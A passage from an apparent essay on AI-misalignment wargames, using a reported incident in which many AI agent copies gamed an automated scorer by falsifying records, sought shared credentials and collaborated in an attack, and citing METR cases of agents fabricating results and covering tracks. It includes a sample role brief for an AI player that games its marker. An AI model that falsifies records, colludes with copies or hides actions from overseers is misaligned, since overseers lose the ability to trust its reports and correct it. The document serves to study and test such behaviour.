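The investigators had a language model label the apparent reasons why 100 agents joined the incident during its busiest hour. The labels included interest in the scorer for 97 agents, in solutions or records of other attempts for 89, and in shared equipment or credentials for 66. There were 367 labels in total, so the average agent had between three and four reasons. This looks more like a mixture of goals than like a card with a single goal, and someone reasoning about instrumentally convergent goals would expect the interest in shared equipment.

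Self-preservation fits less well. Some agents agreed to risk their own tasks, or to end their own runs early, so that others could learn from the result, and some agents pressed others to do so. An AI that valued its own continued running above everything would have little reason to agree, but one that counted the other copies as itself, or wanted to help them, would have a reason. The transcripts don't show which explanation is right, and ending a run does not delete the model.

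The agents did a lot of work on falsifying their own records to fool the automatic scorer, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small trials of this. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, notes in a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. By contrast, an AI player with a typical misaligned brief may spend most of the game deceiving humans.

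These findings need some caution because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, did much of the reading, and the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully. The reasons an agent writes down may also not be what drives it. About 95% of the agents came from a single research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The agents in this incident were also very conspicuous, and an AI that was hiding from people would be less likely to appear in any such record.

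### What future briefs could borrow

A brief based on this incident would start with a small aim and a belief about how others judge the AI. For example:

> You are one of a thousand copies of a model, each with a task. You want to pass yours, but you think nobody could do so honestly. You believe the marker will read your notes. You like to help other copies and will sometimes fail your own task if they can learn from it. You know your developers would object to some of what you do, but you seldom think about them.

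The umpire is also told that the marker never reads the notes. If the players running the company find out what the AI believes, they can correct that belief or withdraw the impossible tasks, which removes most of the AI's reason to misbehave. If they assume it wants power, they may spend the game strengthening their defences. Organisers can therefore use this brief to test whether people investigate a motive before responding to it.

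The incident also suits a game with several AI players better than a game with one. Some agents handed out work, others followed, and some plans broke down in conflict. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand joined the attack. That gives some support to letting one player decide for all the copies on a question like whether to join, but a single player could not reproduce the recruiting and arguments that led the agents to do so.

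Organisers have more than one case to work from. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including by fabricating results and trying to cover their tracks. If a designer bases some of the goals on such cases, those goals will have some grounding in how real systems behave. The draw should still include patient and secretive AIs, since investigators are least likely to have caught those.

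### Do the games only return their designers' assumptions?

Sceptics object that the results of these games reflect their designers' assumptions. *Intelligence Rising*, for example, was designed so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that companies outpaced governments in most games. The same may happen in the real world, but the game is hardly independent evidence that it will. The researchers acknowledge that, as both designers and facilitators, they pushed the story in particular directions, knowingly or not.

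A defender can reply that the assumptions don't determine everything. The rules of *Intelligence Rising* allowed governments to act early, but the players usually didn't. Designers also can't foresee all the consequences of their assumptions. *AI 2027* forecasts that a misaligned AI will build its successor, but in one of its team's own exercises the misaligned AIs more or less refused to.

The reply works for results the designer did not expect, so designers should write down their expectations before each game and seal them. If the designers predicted that the AI would escape by the fourth turn and it does, the organisers have learned little. They have something to examine if the AI never tries to escape because its player found a better plan. Even then, players who share the designer's views may have brought the same assumptions to the game, so organisers should also invite some people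 who think the whole scenario is far-fetched.

### Designs that would show more

Organisers can find out how much of the AI's conduct comes from its brief by giving the same brief to different players, and briefs with different goals to the same player. In an invented example, two people each play the AI once with each of two briefs, and the umpire counts the secret acts they attempt.

| | Brief puts survival first | Brief puts approval first |
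|---|---|---|
| Player A | 6 | 5 |
| Player B | 2 | 1 |

Changing the player makes a difference of four secret acts, compared with one for changing the goal. An organiser who had seen only player A would have described an AI that schemes constantly, even though most of the scheming came from the player. Four games are far too few to trust this pattern. Each game also needs new people in the human roles, because anyone who has faced player A before will recognise the style. The order of the goals should vary too, since players improve with practice.

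The full version takes 45 four-hour games, or 180 hours of play, to run each combination of three players and three goals five times. That is nearly as much as the facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* logged in almost four years. Language models could play the games faster, but they have their own faults as players.

Organisers can get part of the benefit from what Gruetzemacher and colleagues call a decision game, in which people read a short situation and answer questions about what they would do. It takes an hour or two and doesn't need an umpire to make rulings. Twenty people could each read the Meridian brief and decide whether to help with the retraining. If 18 agree to help, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar people who would help runs from 68% to 99%, so the brief seems to lead most people to the same decision. If ten help and ten resist, the designer should rewrite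 the brief before building a game on it.

Repeated games with different goals can also show whether people can recognise a misaligned AI. Before the debrief, each human player writes down the chance that the AI was misaligned. If they average 70% after games with a misaligned AI and 30% after games with an aligned one, they learned something from its conduct. If they average 70% after both, they were suspicious regardless of its conduct.

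#### The AI player's log

Organisers may not write a report after every game, so it is safer to record the AI player's reasons during play. The player should write each entry before the umpire rules, because a player who has seen a plan fail will remember having had doubts about it. Each entry should list the aim, the plan, the options the player considered and rejected, and whether the reason came from the brief, the umpire or the player's own guess about AI. If 12 of the 15 moves that decided a game rest on guesses, the organisers have mostly recorded one person's theory of AI.

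METR's questions about real incidents make good headings for the log. According to The Decoder's summary, they include how an agent's reasoning changed over time, whether it took steps to deceive people, whether copies colluded, and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. A player can write down the answer to the last question, which investigators of a real incident can only infer. But a log written for an audience may be tidier than the player's actual thinking.

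#### The debrief

Before the debrief reveals the AI's goals, the players should write down what they think it wanted, which event made them think so, and what they would have done next. Once people know that the AI was misaligned, they tend to remember having suspected it. The AI player then reads out the brief and goes through the log turn by turn, and the umpire reveals the hidden rulings.

RAND's facilitators already ask participants at the end of the second turn to review their first responses, and in some sessions to consider what could have prevented the crisis. With an AI player, the participants can check their answers. The person who played the head of safety might say that an earlier audit would have stopped the AI. The AI player can turn to her entry for the second turn, where she wrote that she expected an audit and had planned to pass it, but worried that the president might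 ask a second AI for advice, which nobody had thought of doing.
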